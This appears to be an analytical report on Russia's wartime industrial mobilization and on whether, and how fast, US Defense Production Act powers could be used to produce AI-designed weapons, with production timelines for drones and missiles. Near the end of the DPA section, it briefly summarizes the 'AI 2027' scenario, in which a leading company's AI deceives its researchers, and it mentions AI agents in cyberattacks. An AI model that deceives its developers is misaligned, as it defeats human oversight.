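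Corporate borrowing rose by 36.6 trillion roubles, or 71 per cent, between July 2022 and November 2024. The increase was 1.9 times the defence budget for the same period. Kennedy estimates that 21–25 trillion roubles of it was compulsory loans to defence contractors, as The Moscow Times (2025) reports. He bases this partly on the fact that debt grew 2.7 times faster in the 15 sectors he links to the war than in the others. Debt in the chemical industry more than doubled.

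This is good evidence that credit went to the war effort, but the estimate may be too high. The chemical industry also makes fertilizer, and many Russian companies were borrowing at home because they had lost access to foreign lenders or were buying the businesses of departing Western owners. The central bank reports lending only for whole industries, so these loans cannot be separated from ones the state ordered.

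The state has also taken companies from private owners through the courts. Prosecutors usually argue that officials privatized a plant illegally in the 1990s, or that its owner was corrupt or under foreign control. In February 2024 a court gave the state the Chelyabinsk Electrometallurgical Plant, a major producer of alloys for steelmaking. Owners who lose such cases generally receive no compensation, unlike owners whose property a government requisitions. The Moscow law firm NSP estimated in 2025 that the state had taken assets worth about 3.9 trillion roubles in three years.

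Many of the seized assets, such as an airport and car dealerships, had little to do with arms production. The seizures may have made other owners more obedient, but changing a plant's owner does not add machines or workers.

### What the output figures count

Russia keeps its arms output secret, so figures for it come mainly from foreign intelligence services and research institutes. The most complete series for ammunition is in the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *International Security and Estonia 2026* (2026). The series covers shells, mortar rounds and rockets of at least 100 mm calibre, and puts output at 400,000 in 2021, 1 million in 2022, 3.5 million in 2023, 4.5 million in 2024 and 7 million in 2025.

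The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service calls this a more than seventeenfold increase. In an earlier report, the service included refurbished old shells in the 2021 figure but counted new production separately for 2022. The 2021 figure may therefore not be fully comparable with those for later years.

Other estimates look much lower, as a comparison by the Conflict Intelligence Team, a group of Russian investigators in exile, shows.

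| Source of estimate | Year | What it counts | Rounds (million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western and Ukrainian officials, cited by Reuters | 2024 | Artillery rounds | 2.0–2.3 |
| Ukrainian military intelligence | 2024 (planned) | 122 mm and 152 mm shells | 2.7 |
| US General Christopher Cavoli | Unspecified (planned) | Artillery rounds | 3.0 |
| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | 2024 | All types of 100 mm or more | 4.5 |
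| Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service | 2025 | Howitzer shells only | 3.4 |

Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Howitzer shells made up 49 per cent of the Estonian total for 2025. If the share was the same in 2024, the Estonian figure for that year includes about 2.2 million howitzer shells, which is within the range officials gave Reuters. But these sources may share intelligence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

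Production figures also leave out most of the ammunition the army fired early in the war. The Estonian service estimates that Russia had up to 20 million rounds in store before the invasion and used 12–17 million in about the first two years. Factories made about 4.5 million in 2022 and 2023 combined, so at least three-fifths of the ammunition used must have come from stocks or imports. Since 2023 Russia has also obtained 5–7 million rounds from Iran and North Korea, equal to between a third and almost half of what it produced itself over those three years.

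Refurbishment matters even more for tanks. Of the 2,100 tanks the army received in 2023, 210 were new, according to Baltic Sentinel's *British Analysts*. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London research institute, estimated in February 2024 that Russia was delivering about 1,500 tanks a year and that about 80 per cent of its armoured vehicles came from storage. These estimates suggest roughly 200 to 300 new tanks a year. Russia also fitted old unguided bombs with wings and guidance kits, which gave it a long-range weapon without a new bomb factory.

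Missiles and attack drones rely much more on new production. RUSI put output of the Iskander ballistic missile at six a month in early 2023. Defence Industry Europe's *How many cruise and ballistic missiles can Russia’s defence industry produce?* reports RUSI's later finding that the Defence Ministry planned 750 for 2025, or more than 60 a month. Russia bought Shahed drones from Iran in 2022, then bought a licence to build them at a plant in Tatarstan. CNN reported a Ukrainian intelligence estimate that the plant made 5,760 in the first nine months of 2024, more than twice its output in all of 2023.

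| Weapon | Level of output | Months after the invasion |
|---|---|---|
| Artillery ammunition | 2.5 times the 2021 figure | within 10 |
| Artillery ammunition | 3.5 million rounds a year | within 22 |
| Tanks | 2,100 delivered in a year, 90 per cent refurbished | within 22 |
| Shahed-type drones | about 640 a month | within 31 |
| Iskander missiles | more than 60 a month (planned) | 34–46 |
| Artillery ammunition | 7 million rounds a year | within 46 |

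### Why output rose

The law, the directed loans and the larger contracts all came in mid-2022, so national totals cannot show how much each contributed. For ammunition, the Estonian estimates attribute growth in 2022 and 2023 mainly to inherited idle capacity that factories brought back into use, and later growth mainly to large investments. Annual output rose by 3.1 million rounds in the first period and by 3.5 million in the second, so inherited capacity may explain nearly half of the increase.

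Money probably explains more of the rest than legal compulsion does. The state spent about 1 trillion roubles on artillery ammunition in 2025. In February 2024 Putin claimed that the defence industry had added 520,000 workers in a year and a half. The government had no general system for ordering people into these jobs, and unemployment was very low, so factories had to attract most workers with higher wages or the draft exemption.

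Compulsion could still have saved time at particular plants. Overtime rules let managers add shifts before they had hired enough people, and the ban on refusing contracts could bring in a private supplier that disliked the terms. Measuring the time saved would require knowing how many firms wanted to refuse and how many shifts workers would have accepted voluntarily, and Russia publishes neither figure.

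Russian industry needed foreign goods, but a Russian order, like an American priority rating, has no legal force abroad. Firms import semiconductors and machine tools through intermediaries, and until recently the powder industry depended on cotton cellulose from Central Asia. The Estonian service describes a Taiwanese machine tool that went to Qingdao in China, where someone replaced its brand label, and reached its Russian customer after seven months. Connolly (2026), in a study funded by the US military's European Command, finds that Russia adapted to sanctions through partial substitutes and new supply routes. He concludes that it restored the volume of its arms production but did not transform the quality.

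### A partly mobilized economy

Russia never mobilized its whole economy as the main powers did in the Second World War. It did not ration metals among all users or stop making civilian cars. Military spending was probably 7 or 8 per cent of national output in 2025, compared with around 40 per cent in the United States at the wartime peak. In November 2022, Aleksashenko thought it was too early to say that economic mobilization had begun, even though the council already existed.

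Russia's economy did resemble a war economy in some ways. Some plants ran day and night, banks lost control over part of their lending, and the council could order firms to supply the army. An official told The Moscow Times that a maker of car seat covers could start sewing uniforms. But the government used these powers selectively and tried not to disrupt ordinary life in the cities.

Fuller mobilization might have produced more weapons, particularly if it had moved workers and machine tools out of civilian industry. It might also have reduced public support for Putin, and it could not have supplied foreign components. Partial mobilization therefore does not prove that Russia could easily have done much more.

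### The limits by 2026

Because unemployment was low, defence plants had to compete for workers with civilian employers and with the army, which offered very large signing bonuses. Atlantic Council's *Russia will sacrifice its civilian economy on the altar of the war effort* argues that cheap credit kept war firms solvent but could not quickly supply more workers or machinery. Where workers were scarce, extra lending mostly pushed up wages and prices.

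To control inflation, the central bank raised its main interest rate to 21 per cent in October 2024 and began to lower it only in June 2025. Defence firms with cheap directed loans had some protection, but others borrowed at market rates. A plant with a contract worth 100 million roubles might spend 90 million filling it and borrow 60 million for a year until the customer pays. It would make 7 million at 5 per cent interest but lose 2 million at 20 per cent.

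Sergei Chemezov, the head of Rostec, complained that debt was consuming one rouble in four. The Estonian service reported in February 2026 that working-capital loans still cost more than 20 per cent and that companies owed suppliers large sums while waiting for their own customers to pay. It also said that rising costs had made some long contracts unprofitable. Nearly half the subsidiaries of the state's aircraft-engine group were in financial recovery programmes or a similar position. The 2026 budget guidelines forbade investment beyond what existing defence contracts required, which makes further expansion harder.

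The Estonian service expected output to stagnate in much of the defence industry during 2026, with rapid growth continuing mainly in ammunition, precision weapons, drones and electronic warfare. Ammunition production depends on two chemical plants, at Berezniki and Novomoskovsk, which make nearly all the concentrated nitric acid that the explosives industry uses. A long stoppage at either plant could interrupt shell production across the country.

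Russia's 2026 budget planned to cut military spending, according to SIPRI (2026), a Stockholm institute that tracks arms spending. By May, however, the finance ministry expected war costs to exceed the budget by at least 2 trillion roubles (Ma, *Russia warns war costs are ravaging its finances while Ukrainian ‘drone overmatch’*, 2026). The federal deficit for January to May reached 6 trillion roubles, twice the amount planned for the whole year (BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute, *Weekly Review 27/2026*, 2026). Part of this deficit came from spending that always falls early in the year.

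Banks were under strain too. Fortune (2026) cited a European intelligence report, seen by Reuters, that warned of a possible banking crisis as borrowers struggled with their debts. Such warnings deserve some caution, because analysts had predicted a wave of bankruptcies for 2025 and corporate lending was still growing by about 13 per cent a year in the spring of 2026. The state can probably keep its key arms makers open by repaying their loans, as it did after 2016. That would move the cost into the budget, where it would compete with spending on new weapons.

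### What another country could copy

A country without Russia's Soviet inheritance could copy the legal measures within weeks. It could write a lending law before a crisis, exempt skilled workers from conscription, and reuse an existing emergency committee. A government that wanted firms to cooperate could also do most of this by paying them well, as the United States tried with its 2026 munitions contracts.

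Up to 20 million stored rounds and thousands of old tanks let Russia fight for about two years while its factories expanded. Russia could also reopen idle shell plants. A country without such stocks or plants would have to begin with the investments that produced most of Russia's growth after 2023, and it would need ammunition from allies until those investments were finished.

Drones are the most promising part of the Russian experience to imitate. Russia had no large stock of Shahed-type drones and no old factory for them, yet it was making hundreds a month within about two and a half years of the invasion. It had a tested Iranian design and a steady supply of foreign parts. Another country could do something similar with a willing partner and access to components, but no domestic emergency law can guarantee either.

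## Whether an AI lead in peacetime would trigger these powers

Russia's government waited until months after its invasion of Ukraine to give itself broad powers over industry. If advisers told an American president that artificial intelligence (AI) had designed a better missile or drone, the president would already have most of the powers that remain in the Defense Production Act and could use them without a war. But a president who thought the country was ahead might not feel enough urgency to use more than the mildest of them.

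### What the law requires today

The president can use the Act for any programme of "national defense", which the Congressional Research Service says includes military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space and "any directly related activity". A weapon that the Pentagon orders falls within the definition, even if an AI designed it. The president doesn't need a declared war or, for most purposes, a declared emergency.

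| Power | What the law requires now |
|---|---|
| Priority rating on an order | The president considers it "necessary or appropriate" for national defence |
| Control of a material across the civilian market | The material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and meeting defence needs would otherwise cause serious hardship for civilian users |
| Title III purchases, commitments and subsidies | The product is essential, industry can't supply it in time, and this aid is the most practical remedy; the president can waive most requirements |
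| Demanding information from firms | The president considers it necessary or appropriate for administering the Act |
| Wage or price controls | Congress passes a joint resolution |
| Ordering civilians into jobs | The Act gives no such power |

The finding that Title III requires is easy to write. In his oil memorandum of October 2026, President Trump blamed "constrained financing, long lead times, permitting and infrastructure bottlenecks", according to Reuters' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*. He also cited the energy emergency he had declared 21 months earlier, according to *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act To Increase Petroleum Production* (Frudd, 2026). A president could cite much the same obstacles to producing rocket motors for an AI-designed missile.

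### An Act that keeps expiring

Most of the Act has a sunset date, and since September 2025 Congress has renewed it for only a few months at a time.

| Law | When enacted | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Stopgap funding law | November 2025, after a lapse of about six weeks | 30 January 2026 |
| Annual defence policy law | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Stopgap funding law | 2 September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

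Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) records the first two extensions. The third is in the draft text in Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), and The Trucker (2026) lists defence production among the authorities that the final law extended. Congress had not passed another funding law as of 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The Act could be extended again by a further stopgap or by the next defence policy law, which was still under negotiation according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*.

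A lapse would do less harm to weapons orders than to other uses of the Act. The Act also lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, including the whole of the Gulf War. President George H. W. Bush kept military priority ratings in force under the draft law and other statutes. Those laws do not replace Title III, so firms waiting for financial aid would be worse off.

The stopgap law restricts new weapons more directly than the sunset date does. GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that defence funds can't be used to start new production or raise output above fiscal 2026 rates. The Senate passed the law 90 to 6 and the House 370 to 48. If an AI-designed missile had been ready for production in October 2026, the Pentagon could have put a priority rating on the order, but it would generally have needed an exception from Congress to pay for production.

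### Would H.R. 7688 require an emergency?

The DPA Modernization Act of 2026 would extend the sunset date to 30 September 2031 and add conditions to Title I. The Congressional Research Service reads the bill as allowing the president to use Title I only to address a formally declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency.

The bill's wording seems to restrict the president less than the Congressional Research Service's reading does. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) puts the emergency condition in section 101(b), which limits control of a material across the civilian market. Ordinary priority ratings come under section 101(a), which would lose only the words "or appropriate". The president would have to consider a rated order necessary, but might not need an emergency. If the Service is right, even the Defense Department's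 routine rated orders would depend on declared emergencies. The committee that unanimously supported the bill seems unlikely to have intended that, though a court might have to decide.

Even on the stricter reading, the condition would not delay a determined president for long, because a president can declare a national emergency by signing an order. In August 2023 President Biden declared one over rival states' progress in military technologies, including AI, to restrict American investment in China. A president could easily draft a similar declaration about AI-designed weapons.

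Other parts of the bill would help the government act quickly. Officials could waive or revise regulations to speed up the purchase of critical technologies under Title I, and the maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise from $10,000 to $100,000. But market-wide control of a material could last no more than a year, with one possible extension of up to 180 days. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) shows that the bill's sponsor, Warren Davidson, also tried in June to attach the bill to the defence policy bill.

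### The reporting order of 2023

The Act was first used on AI developers on 30 October 2023, when Biden ordered companies training the most powerful models to report on their work and share the results of safety tests. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any system known at the time had used. It relied on the power in Title VII to collect information from firms.

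On 29 January 2024, 91 days after the order, Boak (2024) reported in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the requirement was about to take effect. Trump revoked the order less than a year later, on his first day back in office.

Critics doubted that a power meant for surveying industrial capacity could support a system of safety reports, but no court ruled on the question. The order shows that a president could bring AI developers under the Act in about three months without a war or a shortage. However, asking a company for test results burdens it far less than taking over its products or displacing its customers, so developers had less reason to fight the request.

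### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to get an AI model on its own terms. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted to keep its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February to accept unrestricted military use. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either use but would not let a supplier set limits.

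Officials threatened to cancel the company's contract, label it a supply chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act. The Associated Press noted the tension between calling a company a risk to the military and calling its product essential to national defence.

Under Title I, the Pentagon could have ordered Anthropic's existing model without the company's contractual limits, or a version without the built-in safeguards. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, told AP that either order would be "without precedent".

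Government lawyers would have had a better case for ordering the existing model, which Anthropic already sold to the government, than a retrained one. But the company could have argued that its limits on use were part of its usual terms of sale, and that a retrained model would be a new product. Either argument would have been a ground for refusing a rated order. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought the government might try to overrule such a refusal, and that litigation was a realistic possibility if neither side gave way.

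The Pentagon dropped the idea. The day before the deadline, its spokesman threatened only to end the partnership and designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon made the designation. The company sued in March. Later that month, a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked these measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a second designation, made under a different statute, while it considered the case.

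Because the government never issued an order under the Act, neither court had to decide whether Title I covers a seller's terms of use. The broad reading of the Act in the Sable Offshore ruling that August would help the government in a future case, although that ruling concerned state law rather than a seller's terms. An order that went beyond Title I would also conflict with the Youngstown decision.

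This dispute does not show that the Act is useless against AI companies. The threat may have helped in bargaining, and the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's rivals instead of carrying it out. A president would have more reason to carry out such a threat if only one company had the model that designed the new weapon.

### The White House accord of September 2026

By the autumn, after AI agents were involved in several cyberattacks, officials were more concerned about controlling AI companies than about getting weapons from them. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of leading technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". The Los Angeles Times article *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reports that the 308-word text asks advanced laboratories to follow safety protocols and set up internal teams to monitor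 their progress. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, called the agreement "no substitute for hard law".

The administration chose a voluntary agreement, although the Act gave it the power to demand information. But in October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, threatened to use export controls and other executive tools against AI companies that refused to cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*. Officials seem to prefer threats and negotiation to formal orders, at least while they can get most of what they want that way.

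### Why a lead might be enough

An AI-designed weapon would get a routine DO rating with its first contract, without any official having to decide that an AI lead justified emergency action.

Presidents have also used the Act for purposes other than war. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used it to keep electricity and gas flowing to California during an energy crisis. In March 2025, eleven months before the war with Iran, Trump invoked Title III to expand mineral production. The government is still adding rules for using the Act. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), scheduled for publication on 4 December, gives the department its own rules for rated orders and allocations for energy. The rule copies the Energy Department's system and takes effect on publication, before the public has commented.

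Most of these cases involved a shortage that people could already see or had reason to expect. An AI lead would create an opportunity, so the precedents, though numerous, offer less direct support for using the powers in that case.

The Cold War rivalry with the Soviet Union is a closer parallel. In September 1955 President Eisenhower gave the intercontinental ballistic missile the highest national priority because scientists had warned him that the Soviet Union might build one first. In April 1962 President Kennedy gave the Apollo moon programme the DX rating. The United States was not at war with the Soviet Union in either year, and neither programme had yet achieved its goal. A president who thought AI could design a decisive weapon might well follow these examples.

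Officials already describe AI as a race. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House task force on AI, argued in October that slowing down would not stop adversaries from advancing. The same argument could justify speeding up the factories that turn AI designs into weapons.

### China's mobilization law

Fear of what China could do would strengthen the case for acting early. China's National Defence Mobilization Law, in force since July 2010, gives its government broader powers than the Defense Production Act. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's legislature, can order full or partial mobilization without a declaration of war when a threat arises to China's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security. If the threat is direct and urgent, the government and the military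 leadership can start mobilizing without waiting for that order and report to the Standing Committee at the same time.

Once mobilization begins, the state can make firms switch to military production or expand it. It can requisition civilian property, with compensation, and take special measures in finance, transport, energy and other sectors. It can also give defence duties to most men aged 18 to 60 and women aged 18 to 55.

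A 2020 revision of a separate defence law added threats to China's "development interests" as grounds for mobilization. Chinese leaders could argue that an American lead in AI was such a threat. But China does not appear to have ordered a national mobilization under either law. It can direct state-owned firms and fund favoured industries without one, so a build-up might start well before any formal order that American officials could cite.

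### Why stronger powers would probably wait for a shock

Governments have taken their strongest powers after bad military news. The American priority statute and Britain's labour controls of 1940 followed German victories in France, and the Defense Production Act's Title II and price controls followed the invasion of South Korea. Congress passed the compulsory-order law of June 1916 before the United States entered the First World War, but by then the war had been going on for nearly two years.

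Events in 1950 show how much difference a shock can make. In April, State and Defense Department officials finished NSC 68, a secret paper urging a large military build-up against the Soviet Union. They could already point to the rivalry between the two countries and to the Soviet atomic test of the previous August, but Truman did not commit to the cost until after North Korea invaded South Korea in June.

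The years before that Soviet test are the closest parallel to an AI lead. From 1945 to 1949, while only the United States had atomic bombs, Congress let most wartime industrial controls lapse. It did put the production of bomb material under a government monopoly in 1946, a drastic peacetime control, but mainly to keep the technology in government hands. In the 1948 draft law, passed after Communists took power in Czechoslovakia, Congress revived the power to make companies fill military orders. Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after the United States had lost its atomic monopoly. Leading in weapons thus seems to have made the country feel less need for industrial powers until it lost that lead.

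AI might be different, because the atomic monopoly rested on plants that took a rival years to build, whereas a rival might steal or copy an AI design in weeks. Leaders who expected their advantage to last only a few months might feel pressure to turn it into weapons quickly. But if designs keep improving that fast, officials might wait for a better one before committing factories to it.

Resistance from firms and courts matters mainly for the strongest measures. The aircraft makers of 1940 held out for better terms, and the steel companies won in the Supreme Court. But a company with a good contract has little reason to sue. The Los Angeles Times reports that investors and founders in San Francisco welcomed the profits they expected from defence spending. An AI laboratory with ethical objections, or a civilian manufacturer about to lose its suppliers, is more likely to resist. Even then,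 the Sable case shows that an order can take effect months before the courts decide whether it is lawful.

Spending money is also easier than invoking these powers. The administration's fiscal 2027 request included $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk. Both sums depended on the budget bill that Congress seemed unlikely to pass. A president short of money might therefore turn to priority ratings, which need no new appropriation, but a rating is of little use without a funded order to attach it to.

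| Measure for AI-designed weapons | Likely to follow from a lead alone? | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DO ratings | Almost certainly | Routine defence orders |
| Title III aid | Probably, if Congress provides the money | Minerals, 2025 |
| DX rating for one programme | Quite possibly | Ballistic missiles, 1955; Apollo, 1962 |
| Compelling an AI laboratory to supply a model | Possibly, after a dispute | Threat to Anthropic, 2026 |
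| Rationing materials across the economy | Unlikely without a shock | Controlled Materials Plan, 1943 and 1951 |
| Requisition, wage controls or direction of labour | Very unlikely, and would need new law | Britain, 1940; United States, 1950 |

These judgements rest on a few cases, most from before 1963. The judgements about the DX rating and the order to a laboratory are the least certain, because a president could issue either quickly and without asking Congress.

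Some published scenarios involve more forceful use of the Act. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, the president uses the Act to transfer most of the computing power of trailing American AI companies to the leader. The Act's text gives some support for allocating scarce computing capacity, but using it to effectively close down competing projects would severely test its limits. The president in that ending also faces more than the question of a lead, since China is close behind and researchers have found evidence that the leading company's AI has been deceiving them.

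## How long AI-designed weapons would take to produce under emergency powers

After an AI system has designed a weapon the Pentagon wants and engineers have built a working prototype, the government still has to decide to buy the weapon, pay for it, equip a factory and test what the factory makes. Emergency laws can shorten some of these steps far more than others.

| Step | What could shorten it | What would remain |
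|---|---|---|
| Decision | Officials already have the authority | Their hesitation, which cost 27 months with armoured vehicles for Iraq |
| Money | An appropriation; a waiver of the Title III conditions | Officials can't spend money Congress hasn't voted |
| Parts and materials | Priority ratings and allocation | Ratings don't bind foreign suppliers or add capacity |
| Land | Condemnation, or building on Army land | Surveys and the search for owners |
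| Permits | An act of Congress that waives reviews | State permits, unless the courts accept that Title I overrides them |
| Tools and electricity | Ratings, with special permission for production equipment; Title III aid | The time needed to make the machines and connect the power |
| Construction | Ratings on steel and equipment | The government can't order builders to the site |
| Testing and qualification | A voluntary agreement to share test data; simpler Pentagon rules | The tests themselves, and repeats after failures |
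| Ramp-up | Large contracts lasting several years | Workers' need for practice |

### Money in December 2026

A project starting in December 2026 would first run into the budget dispute. The stalled part of the administration's fiscal 2027 request includes the money for drones and $47 billion for munitions, according to Legal 500. Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026) reported in late November that the House had passed three of the twelve annual spending bills and the Senate none. In early December the chambers had still not agreed on total defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

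Smith notes that the current stopgap law bars most new production and also blocks new multiyear purchases that rely on buying parts in bulk ahead of need. Such purchases are one way to order parts with long lead times early. In fiscal 2025, the Pentagon spent a full year under a stopgap for the first time, and another full year is possible, according to Legal 500.

### A drone made in converted factories

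The best current evidence on how long drones take to produce comes from Drone Dominance, a Pentagon programme that buys cheap attack drones in successive rounds. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth launched it in July 2025, and in March 2026 the Pentagon chose 11 firms for the first orders. The firms were to deliver half their drones within two and a half months and the rest within four and a half.

Roblin (2026), in *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners*, found that the winning firms had delivered 13,440 of 22,320 drones after more than five months. Only three firms had finished. He thinks the likely cause was a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts that comply with the American ban on Chinese components. The government had also not formally accepted any drones from three of the firms, including one that had completed its order, so inspection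 was either slow or had found faults.

Assembling drones seems to have been easier than getting the parts. AviationPros' *US Starts at 'Basically Zero' in Building Cheap Military Drones* describes one Utah factory that makes 3,000 drones a month but pays a premium for parts it could buy cheaply in China. A priority rating would not produce more approved motors. Congress could save more time by suspending the ban on Chinese parts, though American drones would then depend on a rival that could cut off the supply.

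Some delays have causes that American industrial law doesn't govern. Kyiv Independent's *Export hurdles and visa waits for Ukrainian companies* reports that the Pentagon postponed a later round to November because Ukrainian competitors faced export controls, slow shipping and visa problems.

Drone Dominance aims to buy about 250,000 drones by the end of 2027, which averages nearly 12,000 a month from the first awards. The example below sets a target of 10,000 a month. Neros, the first firm to finish, took about four months to deliver 2,400 drones, roughly a week's output at 10,000 a month.

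| Step (months) | Ordinary procedure | With emergency powers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and funded contract | 8–12 | 1–3 | Drone Dominance, or a year under a stopgap; General Motors' ventilator contract |
| Converting factories | 1–7 | 1–7 | General Motors in 2020; Merck in 2021 |
| Securing enough approved parts | 6–12 | 4–9 | Drone Dominance; the Puritan swab factory; upper figures assumed |
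| Inspection and acceptance | 1–3 | 1–3 | Assumed |
| Ramp-up | 4–7 | 4–7 | Ventilators in 2020; armoured vehicles in 2007 |

The example assumes that the money exists when officials invoke the powers. Conversion and the search for parts both start when the government signs the contract, and both must finish before inspection. The time to full output is therefore

contract + the longer of conversion and parts + inspection + ramp-up.

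Under ordinary procedure, the shortest figures add up to 8 + 6 + 1 + 4 = 19 months. If the powers arrive a year late, ordinary procedure applies for the first 12 months and the shorter times apply to the remaining work. A step that is half finished at that point takes half its shortened time to finish.

| Drone, months to 10,000 a month | Shortest | Longest | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure | 19 | 34 | – |
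| Powers at once | 10 | 22 | 9–12 |
| Powers a year late | 18 | 31 | 1–3 |

If the government uses the powers immediately, they save time mainly by getting a contract signed sooner. Getting parts then becomes the longest step, although ramp-up takes just as long in the shortest case. Factory conversion finishes before it is needed in every row, so speeding it up would not make production any faster. If the government uses the powers a year late, the slow contracting is already over, so they save little time.

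These totals may overstate how useful the later output would be. Drone software and parts in Ukraine can need changes within weeks, according to AviationPros, so a design fixed in the first month could be obsolete before output peaks. An AI system might revise the design quickly, but each change could require new parts and inspections, and workers lose some of the benefit of practice when the product changes, as Heinkel's workers did in 1940 and 1942.

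### A missile that needs a new plant

The second example is a fairly simple missile. Its solid rocket motor needs a new factory, but existing suppliers make the other parts. A THAAD interceptor, which already takes about 53 months to produce, would take longer.

The expansion at Camden, Arkansas, by L3Harris, which makes motors for several American missiles, shows how long recent construction has taken. The company announced in December 2024 that it had completed the environmental review (L3Harris 2024), and it broke ground on four buildings in February 2025 under a $215.6 million Title III agreement. By December 2025 it was describing one of its Camden plants as newly constructed (L3Harris 2025). But it was installing the first robots in the new plant for guided rocket motors only around June 2026, and Defence Blog's *L3Harris installs first robots at new GMLRS rocket motor plant* reported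 that qualification and the first motors were still to come.

That plant opened in October 2026, 20 months after the groundbreaking. According to Defense Daily's *L3Harris Cuts Ribbon On New Rocket Motor Facility To Support GMLRS*, the company says it will be able to make a motor every nine minutes, which would be about 13,000 a year on one eight-hour shift, 250 days a year. That rate is planned, and it doesn't indicate how long the ramp-up will take.

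L3Harris was expanding a site where it already made motors, while Avio, an Italian rocket company, is starting from open ground in Virginia. Avio broke ground in late September 2026 and expects to begin production in early 2029, according to Defense Daily's *Avio Breaks Ground On New Solid Rocket Motor Facility*. The plant would therefore take 27 to 30 months to go from groundbreaking to production.

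| Step (months) | Ordinary procedure | With emergency powers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision and award | 6–16 | 1–3 | Title III awards for power lines and rare earths; medical supplies in 2020 |
| Land and permits | 12–24 | 2–6 | Legal deadlines for environmental review; Wilhelmshaven, Calexico and the Utah uranium mine |
| Construction, tools and approval of the production line | 20–30 | 16–24 | Camden and Avio; powers assumed to save a fifth |
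| Qualifying the motor design | 24–36 | 24–36 | Assumed |
| Ramp-up | 7–18 | 7–18 | Armoured vehicles in 2007; Willow Run |

Engineers can qualify the design with motors from a small pilot line while builders work on the factory. Both must finish before the ramp-up, so the time to full output is

award + the longer of (permits + construction) and qualification + ramp-up.

| Missile, months to the planned rate | Shortest | Longest | Months saved |
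|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary procedure | 45 | 88 | – |
| Powers at once | 32 | 57 | 13–31 |
| Powers a year late | 37 | 67 | 8–21 |

Under ordinary procedure, permits and construction together take longer than qualifying the motor, so they determine when the plant reaches full output. Emergency powers shorten permits and construction so much that qualification takes longer than the two combined. Building even as fast as du Pont did at Old Hickory, which made its first powder 116 days after groundbreaking, would then not bring full output any sooner. Powers granted a year late still provide about two-thirds of their benefit, because most of the construction remains to be done.

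The most optimistic legal assumption is that permits would take 2–6 months. No general statute lets the Pentagon waive environmental review for a munitions plant, so Congress would have to pass one or officials would have to stretch their emergency procedures. Using land the Army already owns avoids condemnation, but the Army still has to negotiate with the builder. ExecutiveGov's *Army to Award Hanwha Defense USA Lease at Pine Bluff Arsenal* notes that after the Army chose Hanwha, a South Korean company, to build a $1.3 billion plant for explosives and propellant ingredients at the Arkansas arsenal, the two still had to agree on a lease. A munitions campus in Indiana broke ground in February 2026, 29 months after the Pentagon announced $75 million of Title III money for it, so the ordinary range of 12–24 months may also be too short.

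Explosives take about as long as motors. The Army ordered a TNT plant in Kentucky in late 2024, and TRT World's *Turkish firm Repkon expands presence in US with $435 million army contract* gives November 2028 as the completion date. That is about four years, even though armies have used TNT for more than a century. An explosive newly designed by AI would also need safety tests, and perhaps ingredients that nobody yet makes in bulk.

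### Testing and qualification

Qualification has to show that a motor or part works and that the factory can make it the same way every time. Engineers test motors in heat and cold, shake them, and check how the propellant ages. The two-to-three-year range in the missile example is the weakest of the main assumptions, because even the government seems to lack good figures.

In November 2026 the Pentagon and the Commerce Department began asking about 500 manufacturers and other firms what makes 3D-printed parts so slow and expensive to qualify. 3D printing should suit new designs because a printer can make a complicated part without special tooling. But the maker has to qualify the metal powder, machine settings, software and finished shape together, and Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026) describes the result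 as "multi-year testing hurdles". Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security runs the survey under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it require firms to answer. The answers could lead to common standards across the armed services, but they won't shorten any test directly.

Some of the delay is useful, as the Navy's experience shows. The Navy plans to approve nine printed metals as replacements for cast or forged ones. According to *From Material Maturity to Fleet Execution*, two were close to approval in early 2026, but the Navy held back a third metal because test specimens did not consistently meet the required standard. If the Navy had been ordered to hurry, that metal would have gone into ships.

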